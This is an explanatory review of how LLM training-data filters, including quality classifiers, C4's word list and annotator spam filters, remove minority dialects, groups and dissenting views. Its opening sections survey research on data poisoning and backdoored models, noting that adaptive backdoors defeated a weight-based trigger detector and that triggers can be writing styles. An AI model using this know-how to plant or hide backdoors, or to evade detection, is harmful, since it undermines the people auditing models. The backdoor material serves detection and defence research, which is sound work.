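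Graf and colleagues suggest handling comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages that accept posts without a login, and comparing snapshots of a page to find recent additions. These checks don't depend on how unusual anyone's opinions are. But people without their own websites or newspapers can publish in open comment sections, so a blanket rule against those sections could, like an outlier filter, remove a small group's writing. Graf and colleagues add that an attacker could more easily saturate languages with little text online. Speakers of those languages therefore need protection from attacks, but they also have the least text to lose to an overly strict filter.

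Even an excellent filter only forces the attacker to plant more text. *AI Integrity* (2026) calculates that an attacker would need to plant 287 million tokens to get past a filter that catches 99.9% of planted text, which is only 0.00029% of the very large training collection the paper considers.

### Comparing with trusted data

Developers can also check a small set of examples by hand and use it to judge the rest. Feldman and Zhang's measurements suggest that developers could keep a rare example if it improves the model's predictions on this trusted set. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that useful and useless rare examples look the same if researchers measure only how much each example affects the model's prediction for that same example. Only the useful ones also improve predictions on other examples.

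But the trusted set has to include the group. If a group makes up 0.1% of the data, 1,000 randomly chosen examples have a 37% chance of including none of its members, and it takes about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. Developers can recruit members of groups they know about, but groups nobody thought of will still be missing. For moral questions, the people checking the examples should verify that each answer is sincere, not whether they agree with it. Otherwise the trusted set will reproduce the checkers' views.

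### Testing the trained model

Another option is to leave doubtful data in, train the model and then look for hidden behaviour. This avoids discarding anyone's writing on suspicion alone, but the tests are still unreliable. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger phrase from the model's parameters for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. The method failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had adapted to it.

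Sampling a model's output is also a weak test. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that, of 512 samples from a model with a planted obsession with Harry Potter, only one was related to the backdoor. Comparing the model's internal activity with that of a second model made this sample stand out. The same approach singled out the Chinese model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's responses on topics that are politically sensitive in China, which the paper attributes to deliberate censorship. The test can therefore find unusual behaviour that developers added deliberately, so people still have to decide whether what it finds is unwanted.

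It is unclear whether backdoors leave a distinctive mark inside a model. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with a planted trigger that switches the output language. They compared the ten components most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing a language normally, and their reported overlap works out at three to six components. That supports Khaddaj and colleagues' view of a trigger as an ordinary feature. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studied a model from the same family, finds that the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's normal representation of language. If this separation is common, a detector might be able to use it, but not if it searches only for signals that resemble ordinary language processing.

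Once developers know the trigger, they can search for it and delete only the documents that contain it. Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have the advantage of moving second, since they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen what to plant. Searching works well when the trigger is a nonsense phrase. But a trigger can also be a style of writing, and Souly and colleagues mention attacks aimed at people from one socio-economic group who phrase their requests in a similar way. Searching for that style would also find the group's own writing.

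## Quality filters on web text: ten million websites and African American Language

Filters can exclude a web page from a language model's training data because of its writing style, even when nobody suspects an attack. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard most of it. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports removing about half of the pages for not being in English, then 24% of the remainder for poor quality and 12% as duplicates. Such filters mostly measure how closely a page resembles a chosen norm, rather than how rare it is.

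### How the filters score a page

OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 is the best-known classifier of this sort. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. They took 240 million words from Wikipedia, books and web pages linked in popular Reddit posts, and another 240 million sampled at random from Common Crawl. They fitted a logistic regression, which weights each word or short phrase, to estimate the probability that a page came from the first set. Developers use that probability as a quality score.

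Suppose a type of page makes up a share r of the reference text and a share w of the web. A perfect classifier that had learned from equal amounts of both would give that type a score of

r / (r + w)

A type of page that makes up one page in a million on both the web and in the reference text scores 0.5, while a common type that makes up 10% of the web but only 1% of the reference text scores 0.09. A real classifier only approximates these scores, because it works from words and phrases instead of types of page.

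A perplexity filter uses a language model that has read only the reference text. For a page of N words, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i after seeing the words before it. A perplexity of 300 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 300 equally likely words. CCNet, a set of tools for processing Common Crawl, uses a small model of Wikipedia that looks back only four words. The phrase "add to basket" appears on countless shopping sites, but it would surprise this model because encyclopedia articles hardly ever contain it.

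Hand-written rules are simpler. DeepMind filtered pages for its language model Gopher with a set of rules that other developers have since adopted. A page must have between 50 and 100,000 words, with an average length of 3 to 10 characters. At least 80% of the words must contain a letter, and the page must include at least two of the words "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". Other rules limit repetition, bullet points and symbols.

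Language identification uses a classifier that estimates the probability that a page is in English. Developers have set the minimum probability anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99, depending on the classifier, and they usually apply it to the whole page. A page with the same text in English and Chinese may therefore fail even though half of it is English.

The newest filters rely on ratings from a language model. The developers of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, had Llama 3 rate pages for educational content and then trained a smaller classifier to imitate those ratings, which therefore set the norm for what counts as educational. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, lists FineWeb-Edu among its English training data, along with two other collections that similar classifiers selected.

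Filtering pages against a norm can penalize ordinary good writing. The filter for a recent Somali collection scores each page by how many of its five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) acknowledges that this lowers the scores of news reports containing many Somali names. Names are common in news, and a Somali speaker might consider these reports among the most useful pages in the collection. The developers had not checked the scores against human judgements on a large scale.

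### School newspapers

To find out whose writing GPT-3's filter scored lower, Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They chose school newspapers because they could use census and school records to describe the area around each school. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher on average. Newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but that comparison did not control for other differences between counties.

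Each effect was modest, but together they add up. The average score rose by one percentage point with each doubling of local house prices, or with each 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. By these estimates, a school newspaper from an entirely rural area where a fifth of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $125,000 would score about 11 points lower than one from an entirely urban area where three-fifths have degrees and a typical home costs $500,000. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation between schools.

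An article's subject mattered more. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by 5 points.

The scores also had little to do with other ideas of quality. The filter rated articles from unreliable news sites about as highly as articles from reliable ones. For essays from an English exam, the exam question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Essays about advertising scored very high, while essays about travelling in a group, which invited personal stories, scored low. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored lower than non-fiction.

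These were amateur articles from schools that all used the same website template, so the exact figures may not hold for other writing. OpenAI also used the scores to set each page's chance of being kept, which let some low-scoring pages through. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still cite the study in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* as evidence that developers build their own values into a model when they define quality.

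### Ten million websites

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters on a much wider range of writing. They searched Common Crawl's archives from 2020 to 2023 for websites with an "about" page and found 10.3 million. They learned who had made each site from its about page, then used the filters to score another page picked at random from the same site.

To find people's occupations and other social roles in their self-descriptions, the researchers labelled 1,000 sentences by hand and trained a language model to pick out the words people used for themselves, such as "designer" and "mother" in "I am a designer and mother". On test sentences, 86% of the words it picked were correct, and it found 95% of the roles. It found at least one role for 78% of the individuals. To find a site's region, they used a program that recognises place names and took the country that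 the about page mentioned most often. This method identified a country for 63% of the sites and was 91% accurate in a check of 200 pages.

Developers use these filters with many thresholds, so Lucy and colleagues tested two extremes for most of the filters. One kept only the highest-scoring tenth of pages, and the other removed only the lowest-scoring tenth. If a filter's scores were unrelated to topic, the first threshold would keep 10% of the pages on every topic and the second would remove 10%.

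| Filter | Topic most often in the top tenth | Topic most often in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, GPT-3's reference text | News and media, 27% | Homes, 21% |
| Classifier, pages linked from Reddit | News and media, 32% | Property sales, 20% |
| Classifier, pages cited by Wikipedia | News and media, 28% | Personal blogs, 21% |
| Classifier, Wikipedia | University research, 26% | Cleaning and repairs, 22% |
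| Perplexity, Wikipedia | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% |

The bottom two filters both used Wikipedia as their norm, but the correlation between their average scores for the 50 topics was only 0.38. Wikipedia perplexity correlated much more closely (0.86) with a filter meant only to detect English. A filter's results therefore depend on how it compares text with the reference, as well as on which reference it uses.

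The results for occupations mostly followed those for topics. GPT-3's classifier put 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of estate agents' pages in its bottom tenth. It put 38% of news correspondents' pages and 37% of game developers' pages in its top tenth. Pages that used more of the vocabulary of a high-scoring occupation scored even higher, while using more of the vocabulary of a low-scoring occupation either didn't raise the score or lowered it further.

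Lucy and colleagues also compared the scores with survey ratings of each occupation's prestige. Less prestigious occupations tended to score lower on all five filters in the table, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.23. The pattern is real but weak. Squaring the correlations shows that prestige accounts for about 3% to 5% of the differences in score between occupations. Pay was significantly related to only one of the five, although Gopher's rules also removed fewer pages by people in better-paid work. None of the four language filters was significantly related to prestige or pay.

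### Pages from East Asia

The largest regional gap came from CLD2, a language identification program, which removed pages from East Asian websites 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern European ones. CLD2 removed only about 5% of all pages, so most East Asian pages would still have passed, but a gap this large would noticeably change a collection's mix of countries.

Topic explains some of the gap, because about 29% of the East Asian sites were about industrial equipment and production, which all four language filters scored low. But when Lucy and colleagues allowed for topic and page length, Asian pages still scored lower on every language filter than pages from any other continent. They found that some paragraphs the filters had classed as foreign were in English but full of unfamiliar names of people, places or products. Others were in another language, because the page included a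 translation or its author moved between languages. The pages of an English speaker in Shanghai who also writes in Chinese for neighbours are therefore more likely to fail the filters than those of one who writes only in English for foreigners.

The true gap may be larger, because Lucy and colleagues had already dropped every page that another program rated as 50% likely or less to be English, and pages that mix languages would have been among the first removed. The gap was smaller under Gopher's rules, which do not test for English directly and removed 31% of East Asian pages and 26% of Northern European ones.

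### Where the filters did not follow status

Lucy and colleagues found that the filters mostly favoured individuals' websites over organisations'. They had expected the reverse, since a company can pay someone to edit its website. GPT-3's classifier put 15% of individuals' pages in its top tenth but only 8% of organisations' pages. Gopher's rules removed 26% of individuals' pages and 28% of organisations'. Even within the same topic, individuals' pages usually scored higher on eight of the nine filters that give a numerical score, all except the classifier that used pages cited by Wikipedia. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, which probably explains much of the difference.

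Rich countries had no clear advantage either. Three filters showed a weak tendency for countries with larger economies to score lower on average. Without China, which has a huge economy and whose pages often scored lowest, none of the relationships was significant.

An author's unpopular belief did not necessarily lower a page's score either. Gopher's rules removed only 16% of the pages by people who called themselves atheists, and GPT-3's classifier put 32% of atheists' pages in its top tenth. Those pages may not mention atheism, so these figures are not evidence that the belief itself reached the training data. But they do suggest that the filters respond more to a page's style and topic than to who wrote it.

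Topic, region, page length and whether a site belonged to an individual explained only 1% to 18% of the variation in scores, depending on the filter. The study took only one page from each site and tested each filter alone, but in practice developers run several in a row, which can make small differences larger. If one group's pages pass each of three filters 90% of the time and another group's pass 80% of the time, and the filters' errors are independent, 73% of the first group's pages will remain but only 51% of the second's.

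### The word list behind C4

A cruder filter did some of the best-documented damage. The developers of C4, the dataset Google used to train its T5 model, removed every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep rude words out of autocomplete suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this filter and compared the two versions.

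The list removed 30 million pages, or about 8% of what would otherwise have been in C4. Those pages held about 21% of the text by word count, because they were on average more than three times as long as the pages that were kept. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a page of 400 words has a 4% chance of containing one, and a page of 5,000 words has a 39% chance. A rule like this will remove many long medical, legal and political documents because of a single word.

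Dodge and colleagues grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by subject and found that only 31% belonged to groups that were mainly sexual. They also read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither sexual nor offensive, and several of these discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. Most pages in this small sample were therefore what the list was meant to catch, but the list also removed a good deal of ordinary discussion.

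The dialect results were starker. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier that estimates which variety of English a text is written in. Researchers had built it by linking the words in 60 million geolocated tweets to the ethnic make-up of the places they came from. The word list removed 42% of the pages that the classifier labelled African American English and 32% of those it labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English. Some words on the list are insults when outsiders use them but ordinary or friendly when group members use them with each other. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word lists to filter web data.

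### Newer audits of word lists and toxicity filters

Not all developers took this advice, and researchers have continued to find similar effects. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the harmful-text filters described in them. The filters reduced the amount of harmful text, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

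Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran C4's word list and three other filters on a Common Crawl snapshot from 2024. The list flagged 77% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. A separate list of slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people (3.5%, compared with 5.7% for the other group) because it did not include words connected with transgender people.

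Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. The percentages therefore show which filter caught a sentence, but not how likely a typical sentence about a transgender person is to be removed. Estimating that likelihood would require the same calculation on all the sentences, including those that no filter flagged.

Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. This figure probably exaggerates the filters' errors, because the researchers chose many of the sentences specifically because the automated systems disagreed on them. Also, C4's developers removed whole pages, but the students judged single sentences and could not have known whether a harmless one came from a pornographic site.

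### African American Language in twelve collections

African American Language is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, which many but not all African Americans use. For example, a speaker can say "he at home" without "is". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) measured how much African American Language appears in 12 open collections of training data. They used the same classifier as Dodge and colleagues, and compared the dialect with White Mainstream English, the variety found in most of Wikipedia.

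| Collection | Pages examined | Share classified as African American Language |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | 176 million (sample) | 0.18% |
| RefinedWeb | 968 million | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 2.5 billion | 0.12% |
| C4 without the word list | 395 million | 0.11% |
| C4 | 365 million | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | 38 million (sample) | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 105 million (sample) | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | 968 million | 0.007% |
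| FineWeb-Edu | 1.8 billion | 0.0009% |

The share was highest in RedPajama-v2, which its developers filtered only lightly so that others could test filters on it, and lowest in FineWeb-Edu, one of the most strictly filtered collections. The RedPajama-v2 figure is uncertain. Deas and colleagues give a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, but the dialect pages they report finding make up 0.39% of their sample, about twice their headline figure.

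Comparing all nine rows reveals little about the effect of filtering, because the collections also drew on different sources. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu are a fairer comparison, since FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that the educational classifier rated highly. The dialect's share in FineWeb-Edu was about a thirtieth of its share in FineWeb. A filter that removed the dialect at the same rate as other writing would have left its share unchanged. But this filter selected educational pages, and much of the dialect on the web is in song lyrics and on entertainment sites. It would have removed most song lyrics in any variety of English. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline for this reason, and leave it out when they give 0.007% as the lowest share.

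### How much of it was really the dialect

Three native speakers of African American Language, all with some training in linguistics, checked 1,054 texts from C4. They often disagreed with the classifier.

| Classifier's probability that a text is African American Language | Share in which the speakers found features of the dialect |
|---|---|
| 50–60% | 44.7% |
| 60–70% | 36.3% |
| 70–80% | 36.7% |
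| 80–90% | 30.9% |
| Over 90% | 23.0% |

The more confident the classifier was, the less often the speakers agreed with it. Many of the texts the speakers rejected were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which the classifier had presumably learned from tweets to associate with the dialect. Most of the texts were in the lowest confidence band, so the overall agreement rate was about 42%. If that rate held for all the pages in C4 that the classifier labelled as the dialect, the real share would be about 0.03% instead of 0.07%. The classifier may also have missed pages in the dialect, and nobody has measured how many.

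Even among the C4 texts that did contain features of the dialect, the three speakers thought 51% were unlikely to come from a native speaker. They thought most of those texts had no human author, and the rest included advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect. Lyrics were also common. About 12% of the C4 pages that the classifier labelled as the dialect shared a sequence of at least eight words or word pieces with a hip-hop song.

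This makes the count of lost text less reliable, but it also makes the shortage of natural writing in the dialect look worse. A model trained on C4 will see few examples of the dialect, and many of those will be lyrics, advertisements or lists of names.

### Thirteen of sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues then tested 16 filters on pages from RedPajama-v2, with equal numbers in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The filters included language identifiers, toxicity classifiers, classifiers trained on reference text, and ratings by language models. Thirteen of them gave the African American Language pages lower scores on average, which makes those filters more likely to remove these pages.

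There are three reasons to treat this result with some caution. First, the researchers tested only pages that the classifier rated as at least 80% likely to be in the dialect. In C4, the native speakers agreed with the classifier least often on such pages, confirming fewer than a third. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the test pages were not in the dialect, and the filters may have been marking down other text, such as lists of rappers' names. Second, the African American Language pages were about a third shorter on average, and both Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues found that short pages tend to get lower scores. Third, a lower average score doesn't show how many more pages a filter would remove, which depends on where the developer sets the threshold.

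Two of the three filters that did not mark the dialect down used Wikipedia as their reference text, although Wikipedia is written almost entirely in mainstream English. Lucy and colleagues' results suggest a possible explanation, since their Wikipedia classifier favoured pages about music and placed 21% of them in its top tenth. A page full of musicians' names may resemble an encyclopedia entry whatever dialect it is written in.

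A second test avoided the problem of mislabelled pages by using texts from known sources: transcripts of conversations with African American speakers, tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and twelve scored the tweets higher than the lyrics. But the test included no matching texts in mainstream English, so it can't show whether the filters put natural speech in African American Language at a disadvantage.

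### What filtering removed that speakers might not miss

The native speakers were more likely to find a text stereotyped, or inappropriate for a language model to produce, if the word list had removed it from C4 than if the list had kept it. They still judged 24.5% of the dialect texts left in C4 to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9% to be inappropriate. These texts had often passed the filter because the author had disguised a listed word with asterisks or an altered spelling.

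However, the speakers hardly agreed with one another on these questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.19 for whether a text was inappropriate and −0.02 for whether it was stereotyped. Their judgments are therefore weak evidence of how much harmful text the list removed. The low agreement also suggests that a developer who wants to remove stereotypes about a group would have to ask many of its members and decide what to do when they disagreed.

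Speakers may not want the lost pages restored. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more text without a community's consent can threaten people's privacy, and cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. A model could still need the dialect in its training data to understand what those users write. Lucy and colleagues similarly note that some owners of the websites they studied would be happy to be left out.

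### Filters or sources

Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may affect the share of African American Language in training data more than filtering does. Most filters scored everyday conversation higher than any other form of the dialect, but it rarely appears on the web as text, so a developer who turned off every filter would still have little of it.

The figures for C4 support them. The word list removed between 37% and 42% of the pages labelled as the dialect, depending on whose counts one uses, but putting all of them back would only raise the dialect's share from 0.07% to 0.11%. Most of the shortage existed before developers applied the list. Some of it may have come from C4's earlier filters. One kept only pages that a classifier rated as at least 99% likely to be English. Others, including a rule that deleted any line without end punctuation, cut the 1.1 billion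 English pages to 395 million. Neither team reports how these filters affected the dialect.

In FineWeb-Edu, by contrast, the classifier cut the dialect's share by a factor of about 30, far more than any plausible difference in the classifier's accuracy could explain. Whether sources or filtering matters more probably depends on how narrow a norm the developer chooses. Finding more sources would help most in a broad collection such as C4, but a collection that keeps only educational pages would discard most of the new sources unless they were educational too.

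Developers have little reason to notice either problem. They usually choose filters by training models on the filtered text and comparing the models' scores on standard tests. Deas and colleagues point out that these tests draw on material such as academic exams and video captions, and are unlikely to contain African American Language. A filter could therefore remove all of the dialect without lowering the scores.

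Some evidence suggests that filtering affects the finished model as well as the data. *SLAyiNG* (2025), which introduces a collection of queer slang, found that a model trained on Dolma was better at predicting slang terms whose sentences scored higher on Dolma's quality filter. Scores from Dolma's toxicity filters had no significant relationship with the model's performance.

This fits the idea that the model learned less about slang because the quality filter had removed it. But informal sentences may be harder to predict, and the filter may give them low scores for the same reason. Training one model on a set of web pages and another on the same set after filtering would show how much of the difference the filter caused.

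## Spam filters applied to the people who label data

Filters on annotators, the people who label data, act on opinions more directly than filters on web text, which respond mostly to style and topic. Some workers on crowdsourcing sites click through tasks without reading to earn more, and developers often look for these spammers by comparing each person's labels with everyone else's. They then remove the people who agree least with the others, along with everything those people submitted. On moral questions, this can also remove people who sincerely disagree with the majority.

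### Three ways to score an annotator

The simplest score is an annotator's average agreement with each of the others, usually measured with Cohen's kappa. For two people,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of items to which they gave the same label, and pₑ is the share expected if each had used the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Someone who shares a view with a tenth of the other annotators will agree with those few and disagree with the rest, so the average will be low however carefully that person answered.

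Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, warned that removing the annotator with the lowest agreement always raises the overall agreement, whatever the quality of that person's work. A developer could keep removing annotators until only one was left. Higher agreement after filtering therefore doesn't show that the filter worked. In an example from *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one annotator had left most items in a collection of texts unlabelled. Filtering the items based on that annotator's behaviour also raised the agreement between two other people, from 0.38 to 0.49. The paper treats the higher figure as a description of the remaining items, not as a corrected estimate.

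In *CrowdTruth 2.0*, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid penalising workers for disagreeing about unclear items. They scored each worker's quality by multiplying the worker's average agreement with other individual workers by the worker's agreement with everyone else's combined answers. Unclear items count for less in both measures, and low-quality workers count for less in the average. Since these quantities depend on one another, the software starts with equal weights and recalculates until the scores settle.

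Suppose the same 20 of 100 workers give the minority answer to every question. In the first round, a majority worker scores 0.77 and a minority worker 0.04. Low-scoring workers count for less in the next round, so the minority workers' average agreement with other workers drops from 0.19 to 0.01. The allowance for unclear items doesn't help them, because every question has the same 80–20 split. Dumitrache and colleagues hoped that agreement between workers would help to identify "communities of thought", but an average over all workers hides a community of 20 people who always agree with one another.

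MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, is a statistical model that Hovy and colleagues built to find reliable annotators when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that every item has one true label. On each item, an annotator either gives that label or spams, which means answering from a personal habit that ignores the item, such as always clicking the first option. MACE estimates the true labels, habits and spamming rates that best explain the data. An annotator's competence is the estimated probability that they are not spamming on a given item.

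MACE treats any answer that differs from the true label as spam, even if it is sincere. If it infers that "wrong" is the true label for affairs, every "acceptable" counts as spam. Hovy and colleagues admitted that real annotators don't always give the correct label when they try, but kept the assumption to make the model simple. It worked well for questions with right answers. On three language tasks that experts had also labelled, MACE's competence scores had correlations of 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' true accuracy, compared with 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13 for average kappa. Hovy and colleagues designed MACE to give unreliable annotators less weight and saw it as an advantage that the model discards nobody, but some later researchers used its scores to exclude people.

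### How a spammer can outscore a dissenter

Suppose a large group of annotators judge ten acts, and all agree that eight are acceptable and two are wrong. Three more people then judge the same acts. One is a spammer who clicks "acceptable" every time. Another is stricter than the group and condemns the same two acts and three others. The third has different priorities, and condemns three acts that the group accepts but accepts the two that the group condemns.

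| Annotator | Answers matching the group | Kappa | CrowdTruth, first round | MACE competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spammer | 80% | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Stricter person | 70% | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Person with different priorities | 50% | −0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |

The MACE column takes the group's verdicts as the true labels and makes no prior assumptions about the annotators.

CrowdTruth ranks the spammer above both sincere people because the spammer always gives the most common answer, which matches most people most of the time. Kappa corrects for this by giving the spammer zero, since anyone who always gives the same answer agrees with others exactly as often as chance predicts. Zero is lower than the stricter person's score but higher than the score of the person with different priorities. MACE detects the spammer's habit, but it gives the person with different priorities the same score as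 the spammer.

MACE also loses its advantage if the group calls all ten acts acceptable. The spammer's answers would then match every true label, and the model couldn't distinguish the spammer from someone who was always right.

### Two datasets with known spammers

Fleisig and colleagues tested the three scores on two datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers. In DICES-350, 123 people, including 19 spammers, rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations on a three-point scale. In the other dataset, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, used a seven-point scale to answer 16 survey questions about their work, and 40 of them were spammers.

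For each score, Fleisig and colleagues removed progressively more of the lowest-ranked annotators and compared the remaining labels with those of the genuine annotators. With every score, the average label eventually moved away from the genuine average. In the survey, the error changed little while they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, but grew after that. In DICES-350, filtering by CrowdTruth increased the error much sooner than filtering by kappa or MACE. They conclude that it is best to remove fewer than 5%. That limit is about 6 people in DICES-350 and 10 in the survey, so even a perfect ranking would leave at least 13 spammers in DICES-350 and 30 in the survey.

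Fleisig and colleagues also measured how many annotators each filter correctly classified as genuine or spam. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody at any threshold. Removing a spammer adds one correct classification and removing a genuine annotator subtracts one, so at least half of the people removed at every threshold must have been genuine. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE did better than removing nobody as long as they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and they did best at 2–4%, or roughly three to five people.

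Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's. The spammers who stood out, mainly in DICES-350, gave nearly the same answer every time, so their answers varied less than those of genuine annotators. As the filters removed annotators, the variety of answers to each question generally fell, and it fell fastest with CrowdTruth. Removing spammers of this kind should have increased the variety, so the drop suggests that the filters were removing dissenters.

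Simulated spammers helped to explain the results. All three scores were good at detecting spammers who answered at random. When the spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer, filtering with kappa or CrowdTruth was no better than removing nobody, on both datasets. MACE found all of these spammers in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so the spammers seemed highly competent.

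Kappa's failure is surprising, since it normally gives a score of zero to someone who always gives the same answer. It may fail because kappa is undefined for two people who both give the same answer every time, so the scores of a group of identical spammers would depend on how the software handles those pairs.

The evidence is also narrow, because Fleisig and colleagues could use only these two of the 22 datasets they considered. For many of the others, nobody had recorded who the spammers were. For some, the spammers' answers had been lost, and for a few, only one person had been excluded. In the two usable datasets, the original researchers had identified spammers partly by their labels, along with attention checks and other records. Some of the people they counted as spammers may therefore have been sincere, and the finding that detectable spammers give fixed answers may partly reflect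 how those researchers looked for them.

### One true label for each group

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, changed MACE's assumption of a single truth. Their model allows a different true label for each group of annotators, and assumes that the data arose as follows:

1. Each item gets a true label for each group, with every label equally likely.
2. For each item, chance decides whether an annotator spams. The annotator's competence is the probability of not spamming.
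3. An annotator who isn't spamming gives their own group's true label.
4. An annotator who is spamming answers from a personal habit that ignores the item.

NUTMEG estimates each group's labels and each annotator's competence from the observed answers. If most members of a small group call an act acceptable and everyone else calls it wrong, the model can treat both answers as true and still give a low competence score to someone who answers erratically.

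Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. The annotators labelled 500 items with two possible answers, and each item received five labels. The researchers varied how often the groups' true labels differed and how often annotators spammed. As the groups disagreed more, MACE, majority voting and three other methods got more of the minority's labels wrong. NUTMEG recovered most of the labels for both groups, although it was less accurate for the minority. Its competence estimates had an average correlation of 0.81 with annotators' true competence, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

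This simulation suited NUTMEG because each simulated group had exactly one true answer per item and the spammers answered at random. Fleisig and colleagues found that older methods can already detect random spammers. They also found that the real spammers who stand out are more likely to give a fixed answer.

Small groups also need many more labels per item. In another simulation, NUTMEG was 92% accurate for a group that made up 30% of annotators when each item had five labels. For a group of 10%, it would have needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same accuracy. The two groups agreed on 80% of items, so a method that copied the majority would have been about 80% accurate for the minority.

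If five randomly chosen annotators label an item, there is a 59% chance that none of them belongs to a group that makes up 10% of annotators. NUTMEG can estimate the missing group's answer from other items on which the remaining groups gave the same answers. This works if the small group follows its usual pattern, but it will tend to miss an issue on which the group departs from that pattern.

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on real data from POPQUORN, in which people of known gender, age, race and education rated texts for politeness and offensiveness. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the original ratings, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. To make sure that the models had enough examples of each group, the researchers dropped every group that supplied 5% or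 less of the labels. The test therefore left out the smallest groups, which are the most exposed to filtering.

A more basic problem is that NUTMEG requires each annotator's group as input, and treats dissent within a group as MACE treats dissent in general. In the Pew survey, for example, the few Americans who found affairs acceptable included both Christians and people with no religion. If developers grouped annotators by religion, NUTMEG would probably infer "wrong" as the true label for both groups and count these respondents' answers as spam.

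### Grouping people by how they answer

One reply to this objection is to group annotators by their answers instead of their backgrounds. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, did this for 348 people who had labelled English tweets as sexist or not. They grouped people by how often each person answered "sexist", how often the person agreed with the majority, and how evenly the person's answers were split. On average, the 75 people in one group called 22% of tweets sexist, the 224 in another called 44% sexist, and the 49 in the third called 64% sexist.

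The group of 49 agreed with the majority least, so an agreement filter would probably remove many of its members first. Membership in the three groups was not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country on its own, so a version of NUTMEG that relied on any one of these characteristics would probably have missed the division.

The groups may be less distinct than they appear from these figures. Annotators worked in sets of six, and each set labelled a different batch of about 57 tweets, so some people may have answered "sexist" more often because of the tweets they saw. In the Spanish data, with 390 annotators, two groups scored best on the usual statistical measure. Mohammadi and colleagues chose three, partly because the two-group version combined people who called 7% of tweets sexist with people who called 89% sexist.

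Keeping a group's labels also doesn't guarantee that a model will represent the group accurately. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a separate model for each group. When the last stage of training used only tweets the groups disagreed on, the model for the group of 49 labeled 95% of tweets sexist, and the model for the group of 75 labeled only 1.5% sexist. Adding tweets the groups agreed on corrected the exaggeration.

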